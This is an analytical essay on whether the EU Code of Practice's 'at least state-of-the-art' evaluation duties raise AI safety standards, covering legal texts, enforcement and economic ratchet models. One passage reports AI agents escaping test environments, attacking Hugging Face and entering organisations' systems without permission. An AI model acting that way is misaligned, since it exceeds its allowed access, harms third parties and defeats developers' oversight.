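# "At least state-of-the-art" as a safety standard: do duties that track the best current practice raise it?

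## What an "at least state-of-the-art" duty is, and what a ratchet would mean

An "at least state-of-the-art" duty requires a company to do some piece of safety work at least as well as the most advanced methods of the day allow. Because the rule names no particular method, it becomes more demanding as methods improve, without anyone amending the text. Lawmakers in Europe have used such phrases for decades, for machinery and nuclear plants among other things, and the European Union now applies one to the developers of the most powerful AI models. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers who sign must run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", meaning tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave, for the large-scale risks they have identified. For example, a developer testing whether its new model could help someone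 attack a power grid must use methods as good as the best in the field at the time.

The hope is that a duty of this kind will keep safety practice improving. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary published two days after the Code, called the Code a powerful incentive towards measurably safer practices. But if the required level depends on what companies in the field do, those companies may collectively decide how much the law requires.

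The EU passed the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 to simplify its application, according to the references in *MARLA* (2026), a paper on regulatory learning under the Act. The Code of Practice is a voluntary manual for complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced of these models, which its drafters expected to come from 5 to 15 providers, the companies that develop such models and place them on the EU market. A safety framework is a developer's own document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. OpenAI and Anthropic had theirs before the Code existed. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers, and its supervision is backed by fines. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) puts the maximum fine for breaching the Act at 3% of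 a company's worldwide yearly turnover.

### Fixed, peer-relative and absolute standards

If the Code had instead listed five tests and required every developer to run them before release, it would have set a fixed standard. A fixed standard names a level of performance or risk that applies until someone amends the rule. Such standards are easy to check, since a company either ran the five tests or did not. But a company that knew of a sixth, much better test would have no duty to use it.

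A peer-relative standard bases its required level on what other companies in the field do, so the level changes whenever their practices change. Examples are "test at least as thoroughly as your most careful competitor" and "test as thoroughly as most of your competitors do".

An absolute risk limit caps acceptable risk regardless of what competitors do. For rail safety, Global Railway Review describes European design targets that limit how often a technical fault with potentially catastrophic consequences may occur, and another approach that limits the risk to any one individual. If all manufacturers in Europe were equally unsafe and exceeded such a limit, they would all be in breach of it but would all comply with a peer-relative standard.

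The Code sets no such common ceiling. Each developer defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if its model meets them. The state-of-the-art duty therefore governs how well a company measures danger, but leaves how much danger it may accept largely to the company's judgement. A developer could test well, find something alarming, and still have fully met the testing duty. What it must do next depends on other parts of the Code and on its own criteria. This limits what the state-of-the-art duty could achieve even if it worked perfectly, because better tests reduce harm only if somebody acts on the results.

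### Why lawmakers let the level move, and what it costs

Prović traces the Code to a dilemma in regulating fast-moving technology, where rules that are too specific are obsolete before they take effect and rules that are too vague leave companies unsure how to comply. The AI Act set broad rules, and the Code was supposed to supply the detail. But for several central tasks the Code relies on the phrase "state of the art", so companies still have to guess at some of what is required.

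Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered much the same problem in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The owner of a farm within a mile of a new type of nuclear reactor had sued to have its licence revoked. German law allowed such a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology, and a lower court thought parliament should have set a more concrete standard. The constitutional judges disagreed. They held that fixing a safety standard through rigid rules, if that were possible at all, would mean "regression at the expense of safety". An open wording obliges the authorities to keep adjusting the precautions as knowledge grows.

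There is also an argument from feasibility. Writing about factory working conditions in *Ratcheting Labor Standards*, Sabel, O'Rourke and Fung (2000) pointed out that nobody can dismiss a standard as unrealistic when an established competitor already meets it. A regulator who bases a standard on the leader's current practice does not have to guess what is possible.

The Kalkar judges acknowledged that open wording leaves agencies and courts to find out what the experts know and settle disagreements among them, and that everyone has to live with some legal uncertainty in the meantime. Companies can face greater uncertainty. In *Monetize Labor Practices*, a reply to the proposal on factory conditions, Ayres objected that the proposal offered no safe harbour, meaning a level of conduct at which a firm can be sure that it has done enough. Ayres argued that firms will be less willing to cooperate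 if they expect that nothing will ever suffice. Ayres gives no data for this prediction, but it is reasonable and applies to any standard that never stops rising.

An "at least state-of-the-art" duty also depends on the industry it regulates. An inspector can check compliance with a fixed list of five tests by consulting the list, but enforcing "the best available tests" requires knowing which tests are best, and the companies under inspection hold much of that knowledge. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that industry participation also shaped the Code to a significant extent and that providers keep considerable discretion in how they comply. Under a peer-relative standard, the companies' own conduct is the standard, so the law requires little if all of them do little.

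### Common practice, the best company, or the best known method

"As good as the state of the art" could refer to at least three standards: common practice, meaning what most companies in the field do; the practice of the best company; or the best method known, whether or not any company uses it.

The difference matters a good deal in elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability before measuring it. A model that gets one quick attempt at a hard problem may look harmless, but it may do far better with more computing time, software tools or extra training. The Code's text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation for this reason. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has also compared the reported practices of eight developers with that requirement. Its *Indicator Elicitation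 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists, for example, flexible limits on how much text a model may produce during hacking tests, and weapons-related tests that give a model five attempts and count a success if any one works.

Suppose a developer has a new model and 100 hacking tasks, and its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can solve 40 of them. The model solves 20 when it gets one attempt per task, which is how most companies in the field test. It solves 35 when it gets five attempts and professional hacking tools, which is how one unusually careful company tests. It solves 50 after extra training with a method that a university group has published but no company has adopted.

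The same model under the same legal wording can get different results, depending on what the duty refers to. If it refers to common practice, the developer runs its single attempts, records 20 and releases the model as it stands. If it refers to the best company's practice, the developer has to buy the tools and run the longer tests, and it records 35, which is close to the line but still under it. The developer learns that its model is over the line and needs the stronger safeguards only if the duty refers to the best known method.

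Lawyers and engineers have used the phrase "state of the art" for almost all of these. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on how to assess the robustness of AI systems under the AI Act, takes it to mean widely accepted good practice at a given time, which is common practice. German law since Kalkar makes it the middle of three levels. KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, from a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, lists these as what most practitioners accept, then advanced methods (preferably ones already used successfully in the field), then whatever is technically feasible according to current science. The EU's guide to its machinery law also puts the phrase near the middle. Under the guide, manufacturers should use the most effective technical means generally available on the market at reasonable cost, but they need not use anything still in development.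 The university's method in the example would probably not count as state of the art under that definition.

The Code sets a higher standard. It defines best practice as what providers themselves accept as best, and the state of the art as a forefront that goes beyond best practice. In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) read this as bringing in scholars and independent experts as well as the companies, though they too would exclude methods that providers cannot feasibly adopt.

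The choice affects how demanding the duty is on a given day and how easily companies can weaken it. Common practice and the best company's practice both depend on what companies do, so companies can lower the required level by doing less. They cannot so easily lower a standard based on the best known method, because a testing method that a research group has published stays known even if every company drops it. But somebody must then judge which of several competing methods is best, whereas finding out what most engineers do is comparatively simple, as the Kalkar judges observed.

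### Two opposite meanings of "ratchet"

A ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn in only one direction. People who study regulation use the word for two things that have opposite effects.

Sabel and colleagues proposed an upward ratchet, a process in which the required level rises with the best practice and does not fall back. In their plan, monitors would rank firms publicly on wages, hours and working conditions. Standards would start from the best current performance, firms would have to improve, and the standards would then reset at the new level. The system did not yet exist, so the plan is evidence of how such a process might work, but not that it does. The plan also shows that an upward ratchet has two parts. A duty to match the state of the art pushes the required level up, and a non-regression rule forbids it to drop below a level already reached. A law can include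 the duty without the non-regression rule.

In economics, the "ratchet effect" is strategic holding back, which means performing below one's ability because good results would raise future requirements. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed what happens when planners use this year's performance to set next year's target. The standard illustration comes from the Soviet Union, where a factory that met or beat its plan got a higher target for later years, which gave the manager less reason to try (Bhaskar, *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*). If a factory with a plan of 100 tonnes could make 120, delivering 120 would earn the manager a larger bonus this year but raise the plan to 120 from then on, while delivering 101 would earn a smaller bonus and keep later plans easy to meet.

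The awkward thing is that both ratchets have the same cause. Each arises because today's performance sets tomorrow's requirement. An AI developer that invents a costly and revealing new test might use it proudly, and so pull the whole field up. Or it might see that using the test openly will turn it into an obligation, and leave it in a drawer. (Its rivals would face the obligation as well, which the Soviet manager did not have to consider and which might make the developer keener.)

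Ratchets are also distinct from a race to the top, in which competition pushes companies to strengthen their safeguards, and a race to the bottom, in which it pushes them to weaken them. Anthropic has given examples of both races. Its current safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company had hoped its policy would encourage other developers to introduce similar ones, and calls this a race to the top. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company gave up its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. An executive defended the change partly by saying that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

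Companies can compete to raise or lower safety without any law. Under a peer-relative standard, the legal minimum rises if they compete upwards and can fall if they compete downwards.

### A three-part test

One can check whether a state-of-the-art duty works as an upward ratchet, in AI or in any older industry with a similar rule, by asking three questions.

To test whether the duty raises the best practice itself, researchers can track the leading company or method over several years. A rise alone does not prove much about the duty's effect, since methods often get better and cheaper for reasons unrelated to the law. Comparisons with industries or periods that had no such rule are therefore more useful.

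Whether laggards catch up with the best companies is a separate question from whether the leader improves. If everyone in a field has copied a leader that stopped improving ten years ago, there are no laggards and no progress. A leader can instead improve quickly while the others stand still, which widens the gap. The gap can also close because the leader's practice falls to the level of the others.

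Whether the required level can fall becomes clear when a leading company drops an expensive safety practice, or when competition gives all the leading companies a reason to drop one. Either the regulator keeps requiring the old level, or the requirement falls to match what the companies now do.

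## Legal texts: what the EU Code of Practice requires and who decides what counts

Three glossary definitions largely determine how far the EU's required level can rise or fall. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines "best practice" as what providers accept as best. It defines the "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, and a company can meet that requirement with best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative than either.

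Best practice in this sense is an almost purely peer-relative standard. If all providers came to accept a weaker test next year, that test would be best practice. The state of the art is harder to pin down, but it is more sensible to read it as requiring a company to use the best methods known, whether or not its competitors have adopted them, than to take the definition literally. Under the literal definition, once every provider had accepted the most advanced test, that test would be best practice and the state of the art would have to be something else, even if nobody had invented it yet. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted that, and they asked readers to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose.

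The recitals, introductory clauses that guide how people read the binding parts, raise the standard that "appropriate" sets. In recital (a), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The word "conclusively" makes this exception hard to meet, because simple tests are particularly bad at proving that a model cannot do something. If a small model fails the first step of every beginner's hacking exercise, however much help it gets, its developer need not run the most elaborate tests in the field. The developer in the earlier example, whose model solved 20 of 100 hacking tasks with one attempt at each, could not use the exception, because the model showed some ability in a quick test that could not measure how much more it had.

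In Recital (f), the signatories recognise that the chapter should encourage them to advance the state of the art. If a company can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, its method should count as an advance and be considered for wider adoption. This gives developers some reason to look for more efficient safety methods, but the only reward in the recital is recognition. A company that invents a better but more expensive test gets no exemption or grace period for showing it to the regulator.

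### Where the moving standard applies

The binding parts of the chapter use the phrase "at least state-of-the-art" selectively.

| Task | Provision | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the safety framework up to date | Measure 1.3 | At least state-of-the-art |
| Testing the model | Measure 3.2 | At least state-of-the-art |
| Drawing out the model's full ability in those tests | Appendix 3.2 | At least state-of-the-art, and no worse than relevant misusers could manage |
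| Working out how harm could come about | Measure 3.3 | At least state-of-the-art methods |
| Estimating how likely and how severe the harm is | Measure 3.4 | At least state-of-the-art methods |
| Testing whether safeguards work | Appendix 3.3 | At least state-of-the-art techniques |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Measure 4.1 | The company's own criteria, with a justification and a safety margin |
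| Putting safeguards on the model | Commitment 5 | "Appropriate" |
| Protecting the model from theft | Commitment 6 | "Adequate", through listed measures or equivalents |
| Watching the model after release | Measure 3.5 | "Appropriate" |

Apart from the safety framework, the state-of-the-art duties cover only ways of finding out how dangerous a model is. Safeguards need only be appropriate, which includes being robust enough against people who try to get round them, and keep the risk acceptable by the company's own criteria. Samwald and colleagues list examples of safeguards, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs or giving access only to vetted users at first, but no company has to choose any particular one. Once the developer in the earlier example has tested properly and found that its model solves 50 tasks, it must add the stronger safeguards that its framework calls for. Commitment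 5 does not by itself require the developer to match a rival that protects a similar model far better.

The AI Office could try to close this gap with two arguments. The first is that Recital (a) refers to appropriate measures in general, so appropriate safeguards will often have to be state-of-the-art too. The second is that the safety framework must itself be at least state-of-the-art, and it must describe both the company's risk criteria and the safeguards planned for each level of risk. A framework with lax criteria would therefore fall short, however good the company's tests were. Both arguments are reasonable, but a company could answer that the drafters used "at least state-of-the-art" elsewhere in the Code and left it out of Commitment 5.

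Some of the Code's requirements do not depend on what competitors do. When a developer tests what a model can do, its methods must at least match what the relevant misusers could do and how people are likely to use the model. If criminals could apply the university's published training method, the developer has to test with something as strong, even if every other company has gone back to single attempts. Because this requirement follows attackers' abilities, it comes closest of all the testing provisions to stopping the required level from falling with industry practice.

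For security, the drafters mostly used fixed standards. For example, companies must encrypt unreleased models during transport with at least 256-bit security and review who has access to them at least every six months, or use alternatives that achieve the same ends. The attackers they must plan for include outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A regulator can check these requirements without looking at what other companies do, but they won't change until someone amends them.

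The underlying law, Article 55 of the AI Act, is vaguer than the Code. It requires providers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). "Standardised" and "state of the art" can conflict, because a protocol usually becomes standard only after wide agreement, and by then researchers may have something better. The Code's "at least" resolves this conflict in favour of the better method.

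#### When better methods reach old models

A company must review its framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It must also update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One example of such grounds, according to Samwald and colleagues, is a development that materially improves the state of the art in testing. A developer that tested its model well in January may therefore have to reopen its assessment in June because someone else has published a better test. For its most capable models, the company must in any case send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

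These provisions extend improvements to models already in use, which is necessary for the standard to ratchet upward. But the chapter has no rule against weakening a framework. A company that does so has to record how and why in a changelog and show it to the AI Office within five business days. The weaker framework would still have to be at least state-of-the-art, so whether the Office could object depends on whether the state of the art has itself declined.

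### Comparisons that relax a duty

A developer can also avoid some requirements by comparing its model with an earlier one. Under Appendix 2, it can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model for a given risk if it foresees no materially different way for harm to arise, the new model scores no higher on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and there is no other known reason to think the risk has materially grown. The developer may then skip independent outside testing for that risk and give outside evaluators less access after release. If the comparison holds for every identified risk, it also need not send the six-monthly updates.

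The exemption saves companies from repeating expensive work on a slightly altered model, and mainly lets them compare a model with their own earlier ones. To use a competitor's model as the reference, a developer would need all the information required to assess that model in full, including its parameters (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves), which competitors rarely share.

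Two features of the Code could still let standards slip. First, a model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, so a company may be able to rely on old testing instead of doing new testing. Second, developers may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk. A model that passes this way can apparently become a reference for the next, so several small increases might add up to a large one. As a partial safeguard, a model loses its reference status if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, and the company then has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped.

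Commitment 6 exempts a company from the Code's security requirements for any model that is less capable than at least one model anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing something worse than what is free. If another developer posts the parameters of a stronger model online, the company's duty under the Code to secure its own model therefore ends, even though that model has not changed.

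This exemption compares a model with the strongest openly available one, and the comparison can only loosen the duty over time, because nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have copied. The exemption is still defensible on grounds of risk, since a theft does less extra harm when better models are free. Its weak point is the word "inferior", because Commitment 6 compares capabilities in general, while Appendix 2 compares models one risk at a time. Commitment 6 doesn't specify whether the exemption covers a model that is worse at most things but better at, say, designing pathogens.

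### Who decides what the state of the art is

Eder and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to determine which measures are state-of-the-art, how to settle competing claims, or when new evidence should change what the regulator expects. They propose an answer in their April 2026 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a policy nonprofit.

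The case for giving outside experts a say starts from the glossary, because a standard "beyond" what providers accept needs some basis other than their acceptance. For Eder and colleagues, that basis is validation by the wider field, including civil society. Anyone, including a company, may advance the forefront as long as others can check the claim, for instance through peer review or independent reproduction of the result.

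They propose three criteria. A measure must be available, meaning providers can feasibly adopt it. It must be proportionate, with a good balance between effectiveness and burden, though uncertain or elevated risks can justify more burdensome measures. It must also be verifiable, so that outsiders can examine the evidence.

The university's training method from the earlier example would probably pass. The group has published it, so others can reproduce the results, and the developer can run it. The dispute would be about proportionality, that is, whether finding 15 more solvable hacking tasks than the best company's tests do is worth the extra training. When the result decides whether a model gets stronger safeguards, the training seems clearly worth it unless it is enormously expensive.

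The memo also sets out a process in which experts and regulators would monitor risk management for gaps. Companies, academics and others would develop measures to fill those gaps and share the evidence. The AI Office would then assess the measures and announce changes to the state of the art. In difficult cases it could consult the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that advises on the Act. The Office would keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures and restrict access to sensitive details.

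#### How well the memo fits the Code

The wording supports its central claim fairly well. The definition of the state of the art includes both "research" and "governance", and companies are not the only ones who do either. The definition of best practice depends on acceptance by providers, while the definition of the state of the art doesn't mention them. Samwald and colleagues could have named providers in both definitions if they had wanted providers to decide both.

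But the drafters did not name the experts either, and their procedure lets the company choose its method first. Under Measure 10.1, a signatory keeps a record of its reasons for relying on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one, and hands it over only if the AI Office asks. Eder and colleagues would have outside experts and the Office establish the level first. The Office could plausibly run the Code this way, since the drafters said people should read it together with any guidance from the Office, but it would have to create most of the process itself.

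The three criteria fit the Code's text to different degrees. Verifiability has the firmest basis, because the Code already requires companies to run tests that others could reproduce. Availability narrows the text somewhat, since the forefront of research may include methods that no company can yet use. Proportionality departs furthest from the Code's language. Under Recital (c), efforts should be proportionate to the *risk*, but the memo also considers the burden on the company, drawing on precedent elsewhere in EU law. This criterion gives companies the most room to argue for a lower standard, because they know far more than regulators about what a test would cost them.

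Secrecy also keeps superior tests out of the state of the art, because outside experts cannot validate a test that its developer shows to nobody. Eder and colleagues allow partial disclosure where publishing a method would cause security problems or make it less effective, and they recommend secure channels for submitting evidence. These measures would help a company that wants to share its test, but would do little to persuade one that doesn't want the test to become an obligation.

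#### The objection of legal uncertainty

*Global AI Governance Overview* criticises the Code for giving companies too little practical guidance on turning its general requirements into risk management that works. The Kalkar judges had accepted similarly open wording as necessary to keep safety rules current. The criticism is stronger here because the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* tells companies that signing brings more legal certainty than proving compliance by other means. Yet the drafters also wrote that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

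The Code provides something close to the safe harbour that Ayres had found missing in the factory proposal for one commitment, Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. The Code lists arrangements for this, such as a board committee that oversees risk and an executive who monitors it without also running research or products. A company that has all of them in a suitable form counts as having done enough under Measure 8.1. The Code has no similar list for state-of-the-art testing.

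With a register of accepted testing methods, a developer could look up how to test for hacking ability, for example, and know roughly where it stood. Small companies without large legal departments would benefit most. But if using a listed method always satisfied the duty, the list would work as a fixed standard between updates, and a company that knew of a better test could ignore it until the AI Office caught up. If using a listed method did not always satisfy the duty, much of the uncertainty would return. Frequent updates would ease this problem, but they require a regulator that can judge new testing methods about as fast as researchers publish them.

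### German and American wording

On the three-level German scale, the Code's "best practice" resembles the lowest level, what most practitioners accept, although it counts only the opinion of a handful of companies. The Code's "state of the art" falls somewhere between the upper two levels. The word "forefront" suggests the top level, the limit of current science, but the memo also requires that a measure be feasible for companies to adopt, which is closer to the middle level.

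The difference shows when no adequate method exists. The Kalkar judges held that, at the top level, current technical feasibility does not limit the precautions an operator must take. If science shows that a precaution is necessary and engineers cannot yet provide it, the authorities must refuse the licence. A state-of-the-art duty under the Code is less severe, since a developer that runs the best available test has met the testing duty even if everyone agrees that the test is poor. The Code relies on a safety margin to cover the remaining doubt, and each developer sets its own.

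American state law requires less, and neither California nor New York has copied the EU's demand for methods beyond those the companies themselves accept. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This is closer to the Code's best practice than to its state of the art, because the industry itself reaches the consensus. Since the duty is to describe an approach, a test that one careful company uses or a university has published does not become compulsory for anyone else. New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow California's model, effective January 2027.

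### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed. The list includes most of the leading Western developers, which matters more than its length because many signatories are smaller firms to which the safety chapter may never apply.

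For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55, including its reference to the state of the art, but it has not accepted the definition in the Code's glossary. It could argue that "state of the art" in the Act means something less demanding, such as common practice. If the Commission or a court agreed, signatories would face a higher standard than companies that had not signed.

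Signing the Code may have required little change to companies' written policies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared companies' published documents with a draft of the Code and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures in the draft's safety commitments. This supports Sabel and colleagues' feasibility argument, because the drafters could point to companies that already described such practices. It also suggests that the Code began near the level the industry had already set for itself, so any later rise in the standard would have to come from the state-of-the-art duties. However, a relevant passage is weak evidence of what a company does, and the comparison did not assess legal compliance.

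### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for documents on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler adds that providers of the most advanced models got additional questions about Article 55. According to Mondaq, the safety questions concerned security, independent outside testing and monitoring after release.

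All three subjects are relevant to the Code, but only outside testing comes close to the question of what counts as state-of-the-art. The requests also followed a series of accidents. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that in July an AI agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and that Anthropic then disclosed that models it was testing had entered three organisations' systems without permission. By November the Commission was asking both companies for more information, including how they had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

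It is unclear whether the Act covers such cases. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape while a company is still testing them. The Code's drafters wanted companies to manage risk during development as well as release, but tests during development can be lighter than the full evaluations. They also need not meet the detailed requirements of Appendix 3, which includes the state-of-the-art duty for drawing out a model's abilities.

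The European Commission has published one substantial piece of guidance on interpreting the Code, and it covers a single commitment. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains Commitment 8 and adds a checklist for Measure 8.1. It shows how the Code's measures reflect best practices from other safety-critical industries and turns those practices into recommendations. If the AI Office treated testing and risk estimation the same way, AI developers could not lower the standard merely by agreeing among themselves, because their practices would be compared partly with those of other industries.

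The meaning of "state of the art" could develop in two bodies. Signatories have set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* describes it as a place to discuss new research, comment on draft guidance and hear what the regulator expects. Its members are the companies, though it may also consult outsiders. The other body, the Scientific Panel, consists of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Eder and colleagues want the Panel to give opinions on contested claims. If the taskforce gave those opinions instead, the state of the art could drift back towards what providers accept, despite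 the glossary's definition.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office enforces definitions that still rest in part on providers' own criteria and internal knowledge. Companies decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose that these are decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would help the Office compare companies, but the Office could not determine from comparison alone whether the best of them is good enough.

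To do that, the Office needs to test models itself, or at least rely on people the companies do not control. An open letter summarised by Uuk argues that the EU should build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves, because the most demanding duties rest on those declarations. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely on providers' statements alone. The European Commission's *Call for participants* shows that the AI Office has also sought expert advice on evaluations by assessors embedded in companies. Meanwhile, the Office could make more use of Measure 10.1 by asking every signatory to explain why it considers its hacking tests state-of-the-art. Putting the answers side by side would give it a first draft of a register.

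## Economic theory: when a moving standard rises, stalls or falls

Suppose an inspector scores five companies on the same piece of safety work, and they get 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 points. A peer-relative standard requires each company to do at least as well as its peers. Assume for now that companies below the required level rise exactly to it, companies above it stay where they are, and the inspector recalculates the level every year from the latest scores.

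If the rule is "at least the median", the required level is 40. The two companies at 20 and 30 improve to 40, which makes the scores 40, 40, 40, 50 and 60. The median is still 40, so no company has to improve further. The two best companies could drop to 40 without breaking the rule.

"At least the mean" also starts at 40, but the best companies pull it upwards. The mean is 46 once the laggards reach 40, 49.6 once they reach 46, and 51.8 a year later. The company that began at 50 then has to start improving too. From then on, the gap between the required level and 60 shrinks by a fifth each year. The required level comes within one point of 60 in the fourteenth year, whereas "at least the best" gets everyone to 60 in one year.

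None of these rules raises any company's score above 60, because copying spreads the best practice without improving it. There are two partial exceptions. If the rule refers to the best known method and a university publishes one worth 70 points, all five companies have to reach 70. If the rule applies to each task separately, companies with different strengths can learn from each other and raise their scores until they have all copied each other's best practices. The limit is the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any company on every criterion.

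Suppose that all five have reached 60 and, in a bad year for business, cut back to 50. The median, the mean and the best score are then all 50, so a rule that tracks current practice allows the cut. A non-regression rule tied to the best level ever reached would still require 60, and all five would be in breach.

If one company drops below 60 while the other four stay there, it breaks the "at least the best" rule. But before the others have caught up, the leader can lower the standard alone. If it drops from 60 to 50 points in the first year, the standard drops to 50. A rule based on the best company is therefore easiest to weaken when one company is far ahead of the rest.

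### What a leader gives up by improving

A company that plans ahead will also consider how a better score this year affects its obligations next year. Weitzman analysed this problem, and the simple version below adds a weight so that it can cover several firms.

A firm earns b for every unit by which it beats its target. Each year the target moves a fraction λ of the way towards the performance that the regulator has observed. The firm's own result has a weight w in that observation. The weight is 1 if the regulator looks only at this firm, one fifth if it averages five firms including this one, and 0 if it leaves this firm out. The firm discounts future money at a yearly rate r.

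If the firm produces one extra unit this year, it earns b at once. Next year's target is then higher by wλ, which costs the firm bwλ. If the firm goes back to its usual performance, the target drifts back too, so that the loss shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ each year. In today's money, the losses add up to

bwλ/(1+r) + bwλ(1−λ)/(1+r)² + bwλ(1−λ)²/(1+r)³ + … = b × wλ/(r+λ)

and the firm keeps

b × (1 − wλ/(r+λ)).

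Let b be €100,000, λ be 0.5 and r be 0.1. A firm whose target depends only on its own past performance earns €100,000 for the extra unit, then loses €50,000 next year, €25,000 the year after, and so on. Those losses are worth about €83,000 today, so the firm keeps about €17,000, or one sixth. If the unit costs €40,000 to produce, the firm won't produce it, though it would have under a fixed target. If the target is an average across five firms, including this one, the firm keeps five sixths, and if the average leaves the firm out, it keeps the full €100,000. The shares are the same if the firm makes a lasting improvement instead of a single effort.

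Slower updating helps. With λ at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the firm that sets its own target keeps half. Impatience helps too, because a firm that hardly cares about next year hardly cares about next year's target. At a discount rate of 100% it keeps two thirds. An AI developer that expects the next two years to decide the market might therefore worry less about turning its own best test into an obligation. (It would also care less about any long-term benefit of a good safety record.)

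The formula assumes that the firm knows how the regulator will update the target and that the regulator sticks to the procedure. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) starts from the fact that a firm generally knows more than the planner about what it could produce. The same is true of AI developers and their regulators.

### Leaving a firm out of its own target

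The last case of the formula, with a weight of 0, is the idea behind yardstick competition, in which a regulator judges each firm against the results of comparable firms. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) addresses local monopolies, which have little reason to cut costs if the regulator lowers their prices whenever they do. It proposes making each firm's price depend on the costs of other, identical firms.

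In Shleifer's model, a regulator pays each firm the average cost of the other firms. If five water companies each spend €100 a year per household and one cuts its cost to €90, that company still receives €100 and keeps the difference. The others now receive €97.50, so they must also save money or make a loss. In the model, every firm ends up cutting costs by the amount that is best for society. The American health programme Medicare used a very similar scheme, paying hospitals a set amount per type of case. A five-year study at a travel company, described by the business school IESE, adds some support from ordinary management. Its results favoured targets based on comparable colleagues over targets based on a person's own past results.

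Unlike Shleifer's scheme, a duty to match one's peers forces rivals to follow the leader, which hurts the leader. The calculation above leaves this out by holding the rivals' performance fixed. When the leader improves by one unit, the average rises a little, the rivals improve to meet the new average, and this raises the average again. If the four rivals always do exactly what the rule requires, the leader's share is r/(r+wλ), which is one half instead of five sixths. Excluding the leader's score from its own target raises its share only to about 54%, because the rivals copy the leader and the regulator then compares the leader with them.

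The table applies this to the company with 60 points, with λ at 0.5 and r at 0.1 as before.

| Rule | Required level settles at | Leader keeps, if rivals stand still | Leader keeps, if rivals do exactly what the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least the median | 40 | All | All |
| At least the mean | Just under 60 | Five sixths | One half |
| At least the mean of the other four | Just under 60 | All | About 54% |
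| At least the best | 60 | One sixth | One sixth |
| Fixed standard | Wherever lawmakers put it | All | All |

The rule that raises the laggards fastest also takes the most from the leader. "At least the median" takes nothing from the leader, but it leaves the field at 40. Having more companies reduces this conflict if the rule uses an average. With 15 companies, the upper end of what the EU Code's drafters expected, the leader would keep three quarters under "at least the mean" even if all its rivals followed. The number of companies makes no difference under "at least the best".

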